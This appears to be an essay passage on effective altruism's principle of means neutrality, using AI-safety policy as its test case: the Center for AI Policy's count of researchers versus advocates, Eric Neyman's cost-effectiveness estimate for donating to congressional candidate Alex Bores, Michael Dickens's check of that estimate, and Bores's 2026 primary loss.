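Defenders of effective altruism usually reply that its critics disagree with it about which means work best. Berkey (2017), in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, argued that no version of the critique is both plausible and inconsistent with the movement's core commitments. If a person can do the most good by working for a reform, effective altruism already recommends that she do so. If too few others will join for the reform to have a real chance, it is hard to see why she should work on it instead of helping people she can reach. Berkey allowed that effective altruists might have reason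 to devote most of their time and money to reform, depending on the evidence. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, he borrowed the philosopher Jeff McMahan's comparison to a doctor, whom nobody blames for treating wounded soldiers instead of working to end war.

MacAskill gave the same kind of defence in 2019, backed by his examples of political work. It is a good answer to critics who think that effective altruists are committed to leaving institutions as they are. It is less useful against Broi, who agrees that the dispute arises within effective altruism. He complains that the movement may fail by its own standard, and people who are sincerely open to every means can still use a faulty method to compare them. For the same reason, the defence is less useful against Lechterman's criticism of how donors measure advocacy.

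The difficulty can return in Freiman's version of the defence. He asked critics who favour radical politics to show that the $2 billion donated through GiveWell, which he expected to save over 200,000 lives, would have done more good if spent on anti-capitalist action. Anyone who makes that claim should have evidence. But if effective altruists applied this demand to every reform, they would favour the better-documented option by default, which is what critics of their methods object to. A fairer comparison would use the best available estimate for each option, even where one is much less certain.

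The defence does not contradict Dietz, because he accepts what effective altruists believe about individuals. According to the defence, Ana should give to GiveDirectly if she expects Ben to do so. This is sound advice, but Ana and Ben also need a way to change what they expect of each other, such as Freiman's pledges.

The objection from democratic equality is about whether a means is permissible, not how well it works. Two people could agree on exactly what a campaign would achieve and still disagree about whether a rich donor may pay for it.

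## AI policy as a test: research, advocacy and campaign donations

Effective altruists who worry about advanced AI have tried many ways of reducing the danger, from technical research to election campaigns. Their choices show how means neutrality works when the options are hard to compare and some people think there is little time to act.

The documented link between means neutrality and AI policy is a short passage in MacAskill's chapter. He gives policy work on new technology as one example of effective altruists seeking systemic change. Two research centres, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, were advising the American and British governments and the United Nations. 80,000 Hours recommended careers in party politics, the civil service and think tanks, and employed one person solely to advise people who wanted to work on technological risk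 in government. Open Philanthropy's grants for 2017 included $43 million for potential risks from advanced AI, 15 per cent of the total, but MacAskill did not separate policy work from technical research.

By 2025, people in the movement were arguing about whether additional money and staff should go to research, lobbying or a candidate for Congress. They compared these options by their expected results, as means neutrality recommends, but that doesn't show that the principle caused the shift towards politics. They argued that dangerous AI might arrive within a few years and that governments could restrain the companies building it. Someone who had never heard of effective altruism could favour political work for the same reasons.

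### Research or advocacy

In 2025, the executive director of the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied the US Congress for strong AI safety laws, argued that the movement employed too many researchers and too few advocates. Researchers work out which policies would be good, and advocates try to persuade officials or the public to adopt them. Using organisations' websites and LinkedIn, he counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in American AI governance, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

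He relied mostly on job titles, counting a "policy analyst" as a researcher and a "communications director" as an advocate. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups. He left out government employees, most professors and people working on technical AI safety. He did not publish the names, but he offered to consider sharing them with people with a legitimate reason to see them.

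He omitted his own ten staff, who he expected would soon need other jobs. Counting them all as advocates would lower the ratio of researchers to advocates to 3.1. He also omitted the 22 staff of Epoch AI, a group that forecasts AI progress, and counting them as researchers would raise the ratio to 4. Many researchers also do some advocacy. When he assumed that all of them spent a tenth of their time on it, at half the effectiveness of a professional, he still found almost three researchers for every advocate. He had an interest in the conclusion because his group was running out of money, but only a very large error would reverse the imbalance.

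His case for changing the ratio was that policy research does good mainly by making advocates more effective. A crew of 1,000 builders can use a full-time surveyor, for example, but in a crew of two, both people should build. He counted 56 advocates, so another researcher does as much good as another advocate only if her work makes all 56 about 1.8 per cent more effective. With 1,000 advocates, 0.1 per cent would be enough.

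He thought that most published research was too remote from lawmaking to achieve even that. A paper that classifies the risks of AI might help someone criticise a proposal, which might help someone else draft a better bill, which an advocate might show to a legislator. Unless someone takes each of those steps, the paper changes nothing. Many congressional offices lacked basic information. In December 2024 he met at least five that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers.

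This reasoning works best if advocates already know what to ask for. Research can also show that a proposed law would do harm, which is valuable even if it makes no advocate more persuasive. In 2021, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy saw no consensus even on whether speeding up AI development would be good or bad, and in 2023 he supported some policies only tentatively. The Center's director replied that by 2025 there was enough evidence to justify some regulation, and that almost any safety law would be better than none. He estimated that his group's proposals would cost the industry about $1 billion a year. A 0.1 per cent chance of saving a billion lives, valued at $1 million each, would be worth $1 trillion. That calculation leaves out any chance that the law, or the campaign for it, would make a catastrophe more likely.

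Funders worried about that chance. A failed research project usually wastes only money, whereas a clumsy campaign can entrench a bad law or turn AI safety into a partisan issue. Suppose a campaign has a 5 per cent chance of winning a law that would do 100 units of good and a 2 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is 3 units. If the chance of harm is 6 per cent, the expected value is minus 1. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities precisely, so funders can reasonably demand unusually good judgement from the people who run a campaign. Some also feared that a weak group would use up the little time lawmakers have for the subject. A former employee of the Center answered that AI was becoming a political issue anyway, and that a lawmaker who attends one event on AI safety may be more willing to attend the next.

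The Center closed in 2025 because it could not raise enough money. In two years its staff had held 406 meetings with congressional staffers, and three offices had accepted their edits to draft bills. The former employee conceded that nobody really knew how much difference the group had made. The Center had hired too quickly and lacked a clear direction, and two members of the founding team had left early. The former employee also blamed funders, estimating that advocacy received less than 3 per cent of the money spent on AI safety. More than ten fellowships trained researchers, while none trained people to go directly into advocacy. But after talking to people who knew the funders, the former employee gave more weight to the Center's own mistakes.

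Giving advocacy a small share of funding doesn't by itself violate means neutrality, since a funder may have examined advocacy groups and found few good ones. Refusing to look at them does violate it, unless the funder has reason to think that looking would be a waste of time. According to the former employee, only a few funders avoided advocacy entirely, and none was known to have rejected the Center without at least a brief evaluation. American law also prevents many foundations from giving to groups that mainly lobby. Individuals are freer to support such groups with their own money, but they cannot deduct the gifts from their taxes.

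### The case for donating to Alex Bores

In October 2025, Eric Neyman, who had written about political donations for several years, urged people worried about AI to donate to Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires developers of the largest AI models to follow safety plans and report safety incidents. The governor signed a weakened version that December. Bores was running in a Manhattan district so heavily Democratic that the primary winner was almost certain to take the seat.

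Neyman gave Bores a 20 per cent chance of winning. To work out how much a donation would improve that chance, he reasoned that extra votes would matter only if Bores would otherwise lose narrowly:

1. **The chance of a narrow loss.** In his simplest model, the winning margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 percentage points, so the chance that it is under one point is 1 in 30. Bores has a two-in-three chance of being one of the top two candidates and, if he is, a one-in-two chance of being the loser. Multiplying these gives 1 in 90. A more detailed simulation gave 1.45 per cent. Neyman expected about 90,000 votes, which makes 1,000 votes slightly more than one point, so he put the chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes at 1.6 per cent.
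2. **The price of votes.** At $300 a vote, 1,000 votes cost $300,000. They would raise the chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points, at about $190,000 per point.
3. **The bonus for early money.** A large first-day total attracts endorsements and may deter rivals. Neyman judged launch-day money to be 2.5 times as valuable as money given in 2026, which lowers the price to about $75,000 per point.
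4. **The response of opponents.** Donations to Bores might provoke more spending against him. A discount of 10 per cent for this raises the price to about $85,000.

One person could legally give at most $7,000, which on these figures would raise Bores's chance of winning by about 0.08 percentage points.

Neyman then estimated how much a win would reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. He thought the risk would be 5 percentage points lower if the US government made generally wise decisions about AI than if it made unwise ones. He attributed 10 per cent of the government's influence to Congress and guessed that Bores would make Congress 2 per cent better on AI. He doubled the result because Bores might do as much good in later jobs, such as a cabinet post. The product, 5% × 10% × 2% × 2, is 0.02 per cent, or 1 in 5,000. By these estimates,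 a $7,000 donation would reduce existential risk by about 1 in 6 million.

One reader calculated that this meant paying $4 million to $5 million for each 0.01-percentage-point reduction in risk, and had seen $100 million used as the upper limit for a good bet. But the result depends heavily on guesses. If wise government lowered the risk by 1 percentage point instead of 5, and Bores improved Congress by 0.5 per cent instead of 2, the same reduction would cost about $85 million. Another reader was unsure whether Bores would have a positive effect. He had presented safety as good for innovation, and the reader feared he might resist a ban on the most advanced AI more firmly than the average Democrat would.

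Neyman compared the donation with other uses of $8.5 million, which is 100 times the cost of raising Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point, although he did not believe that $8.5 million would guarantee a win. He thought wealthy donors had already funded much of the best technical research, and that Bores could bring in more government money for it, about $50 million a year in expectation. Training people for policy careers cost between $500,000 and $1 million for each person who would not otherwise have entered the field, so $8.5 million would produce about ten careers. He judged ten such careers substantially less valuable than having Bores in Congress, though perhaps by less than a factor of ten. In December, Neyman wrote that donating to Bores was about 25 times better than donating to standard AI safety charities, or about 10 times better for donors who cared only about preventing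 an AI takeover.

Means neutrality requires comparisons like these, between different methods of addressing the same problem. The comparisons also count against the complaint that effective altruists trust only what they can measure, since Neyman was willing to recommend a donation based on several guesses.

He also compared donating with keeping a career option open. Political donations are public, and he feared that the federal government might refuse to hire people who had given to Democrats. For a technical researcher, he estimated a 50 per cent chance that a future administration would discriminate in this way and a 20 per cent chance that, if it did, she would lose the job because of a donation, or 10 per cent overall. He concluded that she should donate unless the chance that she would seek a government job, multiplied by the good she would do there as a fraction of the good Bores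 would do in Congress, exceeded 2 per cent. For policy researchers, who he thought faced more discrimination, the limit was 1 per cent. For example, a technical researcher with a 10 per cent chance of seeking such a job, who would do 3 per cent as much good as Bores, should donate, because the product is only 0.3 per cent. If a policy researcher had the same expected impact but a 50 per cent chance of seeking the job, the product would be 1.5 per cent and she should keep her money.

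### Checking the estimate

In *Epistemic Spot Check*, Michael Dickens (2025) rebuilt the first half of Neyman's calculation and replaced most of the single numbers with ranges. He found the model reasonable. The cost of a vote was by far the most important uncertainty, and his range for it spanned a factor of ten. In 15 minutes of searching, he found one study of elections from 1990 to 2000 that estimated the cost at $145, and an experiment with campaign mailings that implied an implausibly low figure. He thought another five to ten hours of work could produce a better estimate.

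| Estimate | When the donation is made | Cost per percentage point | 50 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman, October 2025 | Launch day | $85,000 | $40,000 to $170,000 |
| Neyman, October 2025 | Later in 2025 | $105,000 | $49,000 to $210,000, as inferred by Dickens |
| Dickens, November 2025 | Later in 2025 | None given | $36,000 to $380,000 |
| Neyman, April 2026 | April 2026 | Just under $350,000 | None given |

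Dickens's interval is much wider than Neyman's but covers similar values. This is weak confirmation, because Dickens kept the structure of Neyman's model and most of its central figures. For example, he suspected that the 10 per cent discount for opponents' spending was too low, but he had no evidence for another number and centred his range on 10 per cent. He did not model the effect of a win on existential risk, which he called much harder to estimate. His check therefore covers only the cost of improving the chance of winning, and the figure of 1 in 5,000 remains Neyman's own judgement. Neither used the term "means neutrality".

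The price per vote rose as the campaign went on. Leading the Future, a political fund set up by OpenAI's president and a co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz to oppose AI regulation, made Bores its main target. In *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, posted in April 2026, Neyman raised his estimate of Bores's chance of winning to 30 per cent, partly because the attacks had brought favourable press coverage. But so much money had entered the race that he now expected $3,500 to gain about five votes, down from the 12 implied by his original figure.

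Without the bonus for early money, a point costs about $210,000 under the October model. Neyman thought that the close race had made votes 1.5 times as valuable, but that heavier spending had reduced the effect of each dollar by a factor of 2.5. Together, these adjustments produce the new price of $350,000. He still considered the donation substantially better than any other available for making AI go well, partly because a win would show other politicians that they could survive Leading the Future's attacks.

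By June, the fund had spent more than $7.6 million against Bores, while four other groups had spent about $6.5 million supporting him or attacking his rivals. OPB's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* (2026) put technology companies' spending on that year's midterm races in the tens of millions of dollars. Contributions to Bores's campaign also raised the objection from democratic equality, since by February only 12 per cent of them had come from inside the district.

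### What the primary can show

Bores lost the primary on 23 June 2026. That night, CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026) projected victory for Lasher, a fellow state legislator whom Neyman had considered the favourite from the start. Lasher received 41,940 votes (38.9 per cent) and Bores 37,637 (34.9 per cent).

The loss is only weak evidence about whether Neyman's forecast was good. His original forecast gave Bores a 20 per cent chance of winning, and so an 80 per cent chance of losing. A more optimistic forecaster who gave Bores a 50 per cent chance would also have expected him to lose half the time, so the result favours Neyman's figure by a ratio of only 1.6 to 1. Only a record of many such forecasts would show whether his percentages are reliable.

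The result does test one of Neyman's smaller assumptions, how many people would vote. Turnout was 107,890, about a fifth higher than he had expected, so 1,000 votes were a smaller share of the total and a loss by fewer than 1,000 was correspondingly less likely. Correcting for this alone would raise his October price per point by about a fifth, which is well within his stated uncertainty.

The margin of 4,303 votes was too large for any one person's donation to have changed the outcome. At April's price of $700 a vote, closing the gap would have cost about $3 million, or roughly four-fifths of what Bores's campaign had raised by early June. The true cost might have been far higher, because each additional advertisement tends to persuade fewer people. Nobody knows how Bores would have done without the donations, so the number of votes they gained cannot be worked out from the vote count. The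 estimate of 1 in 5,000 cannot be checked against the count either, because it was about what he would do in Congress.

Bores's defeat may still affect AI policy. In April, Neyman had argued that Leading the Future's real aim was to frighten other politicians, and that it would take credit for a loss whether or not it had caused it. He expected politicians to react very differently to a one-point loss than to a one-point win, although he thought the difference should hardly change their view of the fund's power. On election night, City & State (2026), which covers New York politics, listed OpenAI among the winners. Donations that made Bores more prominent may therefore have made his defeat a more effective warning to other politicians. Neyman had allowed for this only as part of his 10 per cent discount, and Dickens had left such indirect effects out of his model.
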